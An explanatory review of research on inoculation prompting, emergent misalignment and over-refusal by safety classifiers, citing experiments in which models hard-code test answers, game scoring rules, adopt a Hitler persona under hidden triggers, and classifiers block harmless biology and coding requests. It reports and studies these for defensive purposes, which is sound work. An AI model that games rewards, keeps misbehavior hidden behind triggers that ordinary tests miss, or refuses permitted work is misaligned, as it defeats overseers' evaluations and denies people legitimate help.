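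Across six experiments, this stratified version left less of the flaw than plain inoculation and kept more of the wanted behavior on average. It also did better than plain inoculation with the same repeated examples, so the prompts made a difference. Flawed examples missorted into the clean set noticeably increased the flaw, while clean examples left under the inoculation prompt did little harm.

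*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested the stratified version on newer open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, measuring each flaw under prompts that didn't ask for it. In the table, each cell shows the result without inoculation, then with it. The first and third rows are percentages of replies, and the others are scores from 0 to 100.

| Flaw | Qwen 3.6 | Gemma 4 | OLMo 3.1 |
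|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding answers to tests | 96.3 → 4.9 | 98.5 → 5.3 | 87.1 → 5.7 |
| Gaming a scoring rule | 78.4 → 16.9 | 80.7 → 17.7 | 44.2 → 31.3 |
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | 29.8 → 17.7 | Not learned | 14.9 → 14.7 |
| Harassment | 24.7 → 18.2 | 22.8 → 19.5 | 8.8 → 20.3 |

The claim about test-case hacking has held up very well, though the clean examples may partly explain this. The results for false agreement and harassment are much weaker, and harassment more than doubled in OLMo. To defend against people who ask for the flaw after training, Africa and Holmes's own method replaces the English prompt with a learned token that users can't type.

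These experiments all used fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and training strengthens those that earn a high reward, so a model can discover a hack and have it reinforced. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time with the inoculation prompt and almost never without it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a much less clear separation on coding tasks. Inoculated models still hacked 23% to 45% of the time, depending on the system prompt, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary model tested under its training prompt. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has nevertheless used inoculation in high-risk parts of training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

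## How trained behavior leaks into other contexts

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which a narrow flaw in the training data makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the replies did not mention the flaw.

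The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, according to *Conditional misalignment*, a follow-up by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues. These included praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice. When the researchers reworded the prompts to resemble coding tasks, the rate rose to 65%.

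Two control datasets used nearly the same coding requests. One had secure code in the replies, and models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned. The other had the same flawed code, but users gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on that dataset also seemed fine at first. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment in ordinary conversation, and it mattered whether the model had an innocent reason to write it.

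### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Every bad example in the original dataset was a coding task, so nothing in the data showed how the model should behave elsewhere. The flawed code in these examples is equally consistent with a model that has become malicious in general and one that misbehaves only when it writes code.

The general change may be easier to learn than the narrow one. Dubiński and colleagues cite Wang and others, who found features inside models that correspond to a misaligned persona and control emergent misalignment. They also cite Soligo and others, who found that broad and narrow misalignment have different directions in a model's activations, and that fine-tuning produces the broad one by default.

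Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning has a general effect and a conditional effect, and that the usual remedies mostly remove the general one. A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the probability of a misaligned answer is

σ(a + b × c)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and c is 1 if the prompt contains a cue from the training data, such as a coding template, and 0 if it doesn't. The number a is the model's general tendency to misbehave, and b is the extra tendency when the cue is present. Since every bad example contains the cue, those examples determine only the sum a + b. Ordinary training would raise a and b by equal amounts.

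| Training | a | b | Misaligned answers, ordinary question | Misaligned answers, question with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Bad examples only | −3 | 3 | 4.7% | 50% |
| Bad and harmless examples together | −6 | 6 | 0.2% | 50% |
| Bad examples first, then harmless ones | −6 | 3 | 0.2% | 4.7% |

In the third row, the harmless examples lack the cue and keep a at −6, so all the bad behavior has to come from b. In the last row, the harmless examples bring a back down but have no effect on b. In both cases, testing with ordinary questions would reveal nothing wrong. A real model has billions of weights and can respond to many overlapping cues, but the results of the experiments below followed roughly this pattern.

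### Mixing in harmless examples

One proposed remedy is to dilute the bad examples with harmless ones. Dilution also happens by accident when a few bad examples end up in a large, mostly harmless training set.

Dubiński and colleagues first tested dilution with 6,000 recipes. Each fish recipe contained a poison, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and the others were safe. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They then asked the models eight standard questions, both in their ordinary form and in a version that mentioned fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each.

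GPT-4o trained with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But its answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. These questions did not ask for recipes, so the model had learned something broader than poisoning fish dishes. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, matched the original model's. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions as well.

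The second test mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. Without the cue, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. With the cue, the rates were much higher:

| Share of insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
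|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

These are averages over the eight questions and at least three training runs. When the cue was present, cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the training mixture lowered GPT-4o's rate by less than three points. Some misalignment remained even at 5%. On some questions, bad answers were most common at an intermediate share of insecure code, and six training runs at each of three shares confirmed that this was more than noise. Using less insecure code therefore doesn't guarantee fewer bad answers on every question.

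The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model. It also appeared when the researchers replaced the insecure code with bad security advice. In that experiment, the cue was a request to explain the answer as if to a complete beginner, which a tester would be much less likely to try than a Python template.

### Fine-tuning on good behavior afterwards

A developer who discovers the problem after training might try to fix it with more training. Dubiński and colleagues took models fine-tuned on insecure code and trained them further on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation.

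After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the Python cue, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the cue. A model that had never been fine-tuned gave none. In one of the trained models, the remaining misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions. The pattern also held with a different set of harmless conversations, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 with up to about 43,000 examples.

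A rate of 0.41% is about 1 answer in 240, so training on harmless examples afterward worked far better here than mixing them in. The toy calculation ranks the two methods the same way, because harmless examples that come later don't teach the model to tie the bad behavior to the cue. But the comparison is rough, since the two experiments used different amounts of harmless data.

Later training can leave much more of the unwanted behavior in place when it covers only one kind of task. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and others, in which models became misaligned after learning to cheat during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks.

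### Prompts that set off inoculated models

Inoculation prompting, which means requesting an unwanted behavior during training and removing the request afterwards, also left triggers for that behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", then tested them with other system prompts. The models gave misaligned answers when the new prompt told them to be maximally truth-seeking or to be direct and honest, and did so especially often when it encouraged them to be politically incorrect.

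These prompts did not have the same effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a copy trained on secure code. The inoculation prompt also brought the misalignment back, but that is weaker evidence of a hidden trait because the prompt contains an explicit request for malice.

Models trained on flawed code for teaching purposes had a similar problem, which the original tests missed. When Dubiński and colleagues added a note about preparing class materials to the eight questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. The rate was near zero without the note, and models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without it. For GPT-4o, the rate with the note was only 0.3%.

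Another experiment used 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions all asked for answers in an unusual format, which came to trigger a Hitler persona. To suppress the persona, the researchers trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked each model its name 1,000 times, always in the unusual format. The table shows how often the models claimed to be Hitler.

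| System prompt during the test | Models trained without inoculation | Models trained with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | At most 1% in seven of ten models |
| The inoculation prompt | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | 0% to 90%, depending on the model |

The second row is the clearest evidence that inoculation created a trigger, because the same prompt had the opposite effect on models trained without it. The third row is weaker evidence, because asking for humor also brought out the persona in models that had never seen the inoculation prompt. The last column excludes the one model in which inoculation failed completely.

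The range of triggers depended heavily on the inoculation prompt. A second prompt asked the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. After training with this prompt, the persona appeared only when the prompt or a close paraphrase was present. Removing either "well-known" or "20th-century" was enough to prevent it from appearing. But misaligned answers rose from 2% to as much as 13% with some prompts, including some that did not bring back the persona.

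### Why opposite instructions can be triggers

The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought back the Hitler persona in models inoculated with the first prompt. The training data gave these models little reason to learn the instruction's meaning. Every example had the same system prompt, so the models could link the bad behavior to any feature of that prompt, such as its meaning, its mention of unexpected characters, or its form as a short instruction about role-play. A prompt with the opposite meaning can still mention unexpected characters and have the same form, so it may trigger the same behavior.

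The class materials experiment fits this explanation. In training, the users had asked for code with intentional vulnerabilities. The note in the test still worked as a trigger, even though it included a promise that the answer would contain no intentional errors.

Using an invented word instead of ordinary English doesn't stop trained behavior from leaking into other contexts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models trained with several system prompts that all contained a new token for a quarantined environment. Every tested prompt that contained the token increased misalignment. Prompts that negated the training prompt or replaced the token with English synonyms often did too, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

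Dymkiewicz and colleagues describe the underlying fault as underspecification. If every training example has the inoculation prompt, none of them shows that the model should avoid the bad behavior under a slightly different prompt.

### Training on the model's own replies

Most of these experiments were off-policy, meaning that the model learned from text it had not written. In on-policy training, which includes most reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies. Dubiński and colleagues expected on-policy training to produce weaker triggers. If the inoculation prompt already makes a model give bad answers, the model has less to learn from training on them.

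The researchers tested this with about 6,000 trivia questions and confidently wrong answers, such as the claim that Mars is the eleventh planet from the Sun. The inoculation prompt told the model to answer trivia questions incorrectly and handle everything else normally. A model learns almost nothing from training on exactly what it would have written, so they filtered the replies by an arbitrary rule. For GPT-4.1, they rejected every reply containing a word that began with "a". They then restored the inoculation prompt and asked the eight standard questions, none of which is a trivia question.

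| Model | Misaligned answers after training on another model's replies | After training on its own replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

On-policy training also eliminated GPT-4.1's misaligned answers under two related prompts, one asking for obvious answers to trivia and one asking for right answers. In the experiment with flawed code for teaching, it cut GPT-4.1's rate of misaligned answers under the class materials note from 8.0% to zero. But it barely helped Qwen3-32B on the trivia data, so developers can't count on it for every model.

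A finer comparison supports the idea that unfamiliar text strengthens the trigger. The researchers collected wrong answers from five models and ranked them by how probable each was to the model they were about to train. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment rate was 0.2% after training on the most probable answers and 8.7% after training on the fourth most probable. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 2.7% and 15.8%. Familiar answers may help partly because the model learns less from them in general, since text to which it already assigns high probability changes its weights less.

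Training on reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that some models write before an answer, also reduced misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers that Qwen3-32B had produced with reasoning turned on. The traces could include a harmless explanation for the wrong answer, such as that the user wanted one. With the full traces in the training data, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in the earlier off-policy experiment.

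However, when they deleted the reasoning and kept only the final answers, the rate was 6.3%. Most of the drop therefore came from something other than the reasoning text, perhaps the format or differences in the answers. Qwen3-32B showed a similar but weaker effect.

These findings may help explain why inoculation has worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, which uses reasoning throughout and is probably on-policy. MacDiarmid and others reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment there by 75% to 90%. They tested without the inoculation prompt, so the figure doesn't measure how much misalignment a trigger could bring back.

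### Activations predict triggers better than wording

If a trigger can have the opposite meaning to the training prompt, comparing the words of two prompts may be a poor way to find triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri et al., 2026) instead compares the model's internal state under each prompt, using two Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

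The researchers fine-tuned the models on five sets of bad advice, covering medicine, finance, extreme sports, law and security, with the "malicious, evil" inoculation prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. The researchers then measured the rate of misaligned answers under many other system prompts and tried to predict which prompts would strongly trigger them.

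The predictor uses the activations at the last token before the reply begins:

similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

Here h(q, t) is the activation vector for question q under system prompt t, and μ is the average activation vector over the inoculated training examples. For comparison, the researchers used a separate text-embedding model to measure how close each prompt was in meaning to the inoculation prompt. They also ran the test on models trained on non-English text in capitals, with a prompt that asked for capitals. The table shows rank correlations with how strongly each prompt brought back the suppressed behavior.

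| Behavior and model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion weights | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion weights | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7 billion weights | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14 billion weights | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity did worst on capitals, probably because an instruction never to use capitals closely resembles an instruction to always use them. A request to write like a public announcement shares little text with the inoculation prompt but could plausibly bring capitals back.

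Kwon and colleagues used different questions to compute the similarity and to measure behavior, so overlap between the questions can't explain the correlation. But they chose the layer that gave the highest correlation, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. Some of the prompts also asked directly for bad advice, and those are easy cases for any predictor. Developers can use the similarity to rank prompts quickly for testing if they know which training context to compare them with, but the study does not establish that similar activations cause the behavior to return.

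### Evidence that inoculation hides the trait

Inoculation could work by preventing the model from learning the bad trait, or by teaching the trait but making it depend on the prompt. Riché and Warncke tested for the second effect, which is called conditionalization.

The Hitler experiment is strong evidence for the second possibility, because inoculated models adopted the persona almost every time the prompt returned. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a small study by Bejjani of a model with one billion weights. In that study, the better an inoculation prompt prevented misalignment in ordinary use, the more strongly it acted as a trigger, and the correlation was nearly perfect.

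High rates under a prompt that asks for evil are harder to interpret, because the model might be following the instruction. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem by using narrower prompts. For a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports, the prompt described the bad sports advice and told the model to be helpful and harmless on everything else.

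After this training, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B answered the eight standard questions, which have nothing to do with sports. Without the prompt, almost none of their answers were misaligned. With it, 28.9% to 40.4% were, depending on the model, even though the prompt included an instruction to behave well on such questions.

The two possibilities can both be true. Riché and Warncke argue that the model quickly learns to tie the bad trait to the prompt, which removes the need to learn a general version. On that account, inoculation prevents the model from becoming misaligned in ordinary use, but the conditional version of the trait remains in the weights.

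*Inoculation Adapters* replaces the inoculation prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays fixed during fine-tuning. The paper calls a prompt a surprising backdoor if it brings out the bad trait without asking for it, and reports substantially fewer of these than with inoculation prompts. A gated version of the adapter preserved more of the wanted behavior but reduced these backdoors by less.

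### Using the inoculation prompt on only part of the data

Stratified inoculation prompting, described earlier, addresses the underspecification directly by putting clean examples under other prompts.

The clean examples have four kinds of prompts. For a model that should learn French without learning to write in capitals, Dymkiewicz and colleagues used these:

| Kind of prompt | Example |
|---|---|
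| Neutral | A request to be a supportive assistant |
| Unrelated statement | A fact about where snow leopards live |
| Opposite meaning | An instruction to write only in lowercase |
| Direct negation | An instruction to reject the inoculation prompt, which it then quotes |

The first two kinds show the model that it should write normal French in ordinary contexts. The last two show it that it should not use capitals even when the prompt closely resembles the inoculation prompt. Ordinary inoculation lacks these contrasts.

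Putting all the clean examples under a single neutral prompt reduced leakage on average, but varying the prompts reduced it further. In one of the six experiments, where the unwanted trait was a poetic style, the single prompt produced more leakage than plain inoculation. With varied prompts, the benefit extended to kinds of prompts that the researchers had kept out of training. In all three experiments with harmful advice, broad misalignment was also lower than with plain inoculation.

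In an early account of five experiments, leakage fell to the level of models trained only on clean data. In the later paper on six experiments, Dymkiewicz and colleagues report that leakage stayed above that level when averaged over all the prompts that didn't ask for the flaw. Under the standard helpful-assistant prompt alone, leakage was about as low as in the models trained only on clean data.

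The method's main drawback is that someone has to find examples they are confident are clean. Only a small number are needed. Repeating a clean 5% of the data until it made up a quarter of training limited leakage about as well as having 25% or 50% distinct clean examples. Training on the clean 5% alone is simpler, but those models learned much less of the wanted behavior. Training them for as long as the stratified version improved this but seriously damaged the quality of their replies. All the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the learned boundary would persist after later reinforcement learning.

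The exact inoculation prompt still triggers the flaw, because the method trains the model to show the flaw under that prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried to weaken this trigger by replacing some of the flawed replies under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The flaw became less common under that prompt, roughly in proportion to the share of flawed replies replaced. Replacing half of them would leave about half of the effect, which is too much if users can type the prompt.

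They also tried adding a password to the inoculation prompt. Flawed training examples had the correct password, while some clean examples had the same prompt with a wrong password or none. After training, the correct password brought out the flaw much more strongly than any wrong or altered one. A server could then remove the password from user requests, though the developer would have to keep that filter working as long as the model was in use. In some experiments, the correct password brought out part of the flaw even under a neutral prompt.

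### Consistency training

Consistency training tries to remove the trigger after inoculation, by teaching the model to answer the same way whether the trigger is present or not. Gautam and colleagues started with their inoculated models and used a version called bias-augmented consistency training, which works on the text of the replies. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask the inoculated model questions without the inoculation prompt, and save about 200 of its replies.
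2. Put the inoculation prompt back in front of the same questions.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved replies, going through the data once.

For a question q, an inoculation prompt p and a saved reply y, the training loss is:

loss = −Σ_t log P(y_t | p, q, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

The loss is small when the model, given the prompt, assigns high probability to each token of the reply it wrote without the prompt. These replies serve as the good examples, so nobody has to write new ones.

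On the extreme sports data, all three models gave misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time with the inoculation prompt, and this rate fell to nearly zero. The rate without the prompt stayed near zero. On data with bad medical or financial advice, the average rate with the prompt fell to 2% or less. Further training on 200 ordinary instructions only partly reduced the problem, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement.

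The repair also worked on prompts it had not used. Gautam and colleagues tested 17 of these, including paraphrases and indirect cues. One told the model that it was an extreme-sports professional talking to a friend and should skip the disclaimers. For the sports models, misalignment was at most 3% under every paraphrase and indirect cue. Under every prompt except the most openly malicious one, it was at most 4% for the models trained on medical advice and 2% for those trained on financial advice.

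The method needs only about 200 examples and one pass of training, but it has drawbacks. The developer has to know the trigger or something close to it. The repair also removes the behavior under the inoculation prompt, which is a problem if an authorized user needs it there. And because the saved replies come from the inoculated model, any faults in its ordinary behavior become training targets too. Gautam and colleagues tried filtering out misaligned replies, which left about 126 examples for each model, and the repair worked both with and without the filtering.

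Teaching a model to be consistent in one situation can also make it behave worse in another. In a separate experiment, Gautam and colleagues used the same technique to keep Gemma 3 27B calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers. They then tested the model on questions followed by biographical facts about people such as Hitler and Osama bin Laden, which can lead a model to adopt their views. Its average alignment score fell from 77.8 to 48.0 out of 100. Gautam and colleagues think the model had learned to cooperate calmly with whatever the user wanted, including requests to play a mass murderer.

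## When harmless requests are blocked

Over-triggering mostly happens on requests close to the harm a gate is meant to catch, whereas leakage can appear on subjects far from the training data. Over-triggering therefore most affects people whose ordinary work sounds dangerous, such as nurses, chemists and security engineers.

### Why gates fire on harmless requests

Models refuse some harmless requests because of a single word. Röttger and colleagues, who built XSTest, attributed this to lexical overfitting. If "kill" and "bomb" appear in training mostly in requests that deserve a refusal, the model can learn to treat the words themselves as warning signs. XSTest has ten types of safe prompts, including ones that use words with two meanings, use figures of speech, ask for definitions, or ask about violent events in history.

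Other false alarms come from gaps in the training data. A gate trained only on weapons questions and everyday chat can learn to separate them by subject alone, because no example penalizes it for firing on a harmless question about how soap works. Adding harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones corrects this, as the contrast examples of Jain and colleagues did in refusal training.

Better data helps much less with dual-use subjects, where the same request can serve a good or a bad purpose. Anthropic gives two medical examples: making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with either could come from a drug developer or from someone posing as one. In cybersecurity, Anthropic says a legitimate penetration test (an authorized attempt to break into a system)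 differs from an attack in who is doing the work and with whose permission. The prompt may mention neither, and an attacker can lie about both. A gate that uses only the text will block some honest professionals or help some attackers, however accurately it interprets the request.

### What over-refusal benchmarks measure

XSTest was small enough for people to write by hand. For OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues published in 2024, a language model rewrote harmful prompts into harmless ones that still sounded alarming, and other models filtered out any that remained harmful. This produced 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including about 1,000 that were especially likely to cause false refusals. OR-Bench also includes 600 harmful prompts, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

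Models that rejected more of the harmful prompts also tended to reject more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. This suggests that the models of the time differed mainly in how cautious they were, and much less in how well they could tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

Scores on the older test, XSTest, have improved since Llama 2, which refused many of its safe prompts. Sheng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered more than nine in ten of them. The comparison is rough because different teams graded the replies, but refusals of harmless prompts over words like "kill" have clearly become less common.

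A model can do well on such tests while the product around it still blocks many requests. The system card for Claude Fable 5, the safety document released with the model, reports very low rates of over-refusal in the model's own replies to prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias (Anthropic, 2026). It also describes separate classifiers that Anthropic had built for robustness and coverage, leaving precision for later. Those classifiers caused most of the complaints about Fable 5, and testing the model alone would not have revealed the problem.

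### Grading the answer instead of the request

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 with a different kind of safety training, called safe completion. OpenAI had trained its earlier models to either answer a request fully or refuse it. That works for openly malicious prompts, but it handles dual-use ones badly, because the model gives every detail if the user seems honest and nothing otherwise.

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI described the replacement in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores how safe the reply is under OpenAI's content policy and another scores how helpful it is. The reward is the product of the two:

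reward = helpfulness × safety

A reply can be helpful by doing the task, or by declining and offering something useful instead. Suppose a user asks how to set off a homemade firework, and both scores run from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quantities and ignition settings | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A one-sentence refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
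| General principles, safety advice and a pointer to licensed suppliers | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Because the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, a reply with a safety score of zero gets a total of zero, however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but scores low because it is unhelpful. The highest-scoring reply gives as much help as the policy allows, and the model doesn't have to work out whether the user intends harm.

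OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier reasoning model trained with the older refusal method, and also ran a controlled experiment in which only the safety training differed. In both comparisons, replies were safer with safe-completion training, especially on dual-use prompts, and considerably more helpful. When models trained this way gave unsafe replies, the harm was usually less severe. GPT-5 also improved on o3 in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is needed to isolate the effect of the safety training. It is good evidence that the training caused the improvements, although OpenAI designed and graded both comparisons itself.

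The method depends on someone deciding how much detail is too much. It also scores replies one at a time, so a patient user might collect several general answers that are acceptable individually but unacceptable when combined. For biology, OpenAI also gave GPT-5 the two-tier filter that first checks a message's topic.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic took a blunter approach with Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. The model has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but differs in the classifiers around it. At launch, Anthropic said these classifiers would flag requests in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on another model's outputs). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and users saw a notice.

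Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The company said it blocked far more with Fable 5 because it was worried about well-funded groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because the model had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the underlying model predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It did better than specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

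So Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus, including harmless ones. It later said the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. This decision gave programmers and analysts the new model sooner but left biologists with a weaker one.

A gate should be more cautious when it falls back to another model instead of refusing. The earlier rule for setting the threshold gave about 0.1% for a harm as bad as 1,000 wrongful refusals. If a needless fallback does a tenth as much damage as a wrongful refusal, the threshold drops to about 0.01%. The gate can then justifiably catch more harmless requests, which may be part of why Anthropic was willing to draw the line so broadly.

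The most quoted example of the result came from a journalist at the newsletter Understanding AI. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after the launch. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally. The wording contains nothing alarming, so lexical overfitting is an unlikely explanation. The classifier was responding to the subject of the question, much as Anthropic had set it to do.

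### How much is 5% of sessions?

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes cases where they triggered correctly, and a session can contain many requests, so it doesn't measure how often harmless requests are blocked.

If every session had ten requests, each with the same independent chance of triggering a fallback, then fallbacks in 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.5% of requests. That is ten times the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported for Anthropic's earlier weapons classifiers, although those classifiers covered far fewer subjects.

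The average also doesn't show who was affected. A novelist might never have seen a fallback, while a biology student would have seen one in nearly every session. Some of those students presumably stopped asking Fable 5 about biology, which would have lowered the reported rate even if the classifier had not improved.

Fable 5 was not the first Claude model to draw such complaints. In April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, filed more than 30 reports of safeguards blocking harmless content, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. The examples included prompts in Russian, computational work on protein structure and teaching material for a cybersecurity lab. These reports show that the problem existed but not how common it was, because most people whose requests are wrongly blocked don't report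 it.

### The safety margin in cybersecurity

Anthropic did not try to block all cybersecurity work on Fable 5. Anthropic sorts it into four categories, with a separate intention for each:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can restrict access to users it trusts |
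| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs, studying how malware works | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose, spans the bottom two rows. A request has to look very clearly safe to avoid being blocked. After a bypass in June, Anthropic added another cybersecurity classifier, which it said would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

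A harmless request can therefore be blocked for different reasons. A debugging question is blocked either by mistake or because of the safety margin, and a better classifier would fix both problems. But Anthropic intends to block penetration tests, even when the tester has a signed contract from the system's owner, so a better classifier would block them more reliably.

Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on out-of-scope content, and it counts dual-use biology as in scope. If a vaccine researcher asks about virology and is redirected to Opus, that may well count as a correct firing. The false-positive rate could therefore fall to zero even if every working virologist were still blocked.

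### Text that the user never typed

A user can also lose access to Fable 5 without having written anything suspicious. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including uploaded files, web search results, stored memory about the user, and material from connected services such as email.

It makes sense for classifiers to check all the text a model reads. If they checked only the latest message, an attacker could put the dangerous question in a file and type "please answer the question in the attachment". But checking more text creates more chances for error. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless documents, someone who pastes in a single document will rarely notice. A coding agent that opens 200 files in a session would have about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm,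 assuming the errors are independent.

One flagged message can also trigger more than one fallback. A chatbot has no separate memory of earlier turns, so the software gives it the whole conversation each time it writes a reply, and the classifiers check all of that text again. After a fallback, the conversation stays with Opus by default. A user who switches back to Fable 5 may immediately trigger another fallback, even with a harmless new question, because the flagged message is still in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing that message before trying again.

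A false alarm on the third turn of a long conversation can thus affect all the later turns, so counting fallbacks understates the harm from an error. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged message then pauses the conversation until they edit it or choose a weaker model themselves.

Developers who use Anthropic's programming interface receive only a reason for the refusal when a request is flagged, unless they have set up a fallback. This created problems for people evaluating Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that most evaluators used this interface and received refusals on flagged tasks. Those who used Claude Code got answers from Opus instead, and had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

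Anthropic charges for some of these blocks. If a biology, distillation or AI development classifier fires before the model has written anything, the customer still pays for the request. The charge is meant to make probing the safeguards expensive. Cybersecurity blocks at the same stage are free. Anthropic says it treats them differently because the three charged categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. It gives no figures, and for biology the claim depends on counting dual-use research as within the classifier's scope.

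### The August retraining

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier for Fable 5 after several weeks of work. It first rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier on data based on the new rules and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

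This applies the near-miss remedy on a large scale, because detailed exceptions, such as one for questions about blood tests, produce training examples of both requests that should be blocked and similar ones that should be allowed.

In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. People could now use Fable 5 to interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and health professionals could get more help with clinical work. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

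Users had mixed reactions. *'Access versus catastrophe'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the blocking had become a running joke by then. One observer joked that the updated model still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Others had reported sessions that stopped mid-task.

Anthropic's August announcement applied the 85% reduction to biology-related fallbacks in general, but in September its *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two reductions could differ. Suppose 900 of 1,000 biology fallbacks at launch were harmless elementary questions and 100 were dual-use research. If the elementary ones fell by 85% and the rest didn't change, 235 fallbacks would remain, an overall drop of 76.5%. The September description fits better with what stayed blocked, but ordinary users saw a large improvement either way.

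### What the 85% leaves out

The announcement gives no figure for the change in missed harmful requests. This is the most important omission, because when harmful requests are rare, the number of fallbacks is almost no help in estimating how many were missed.

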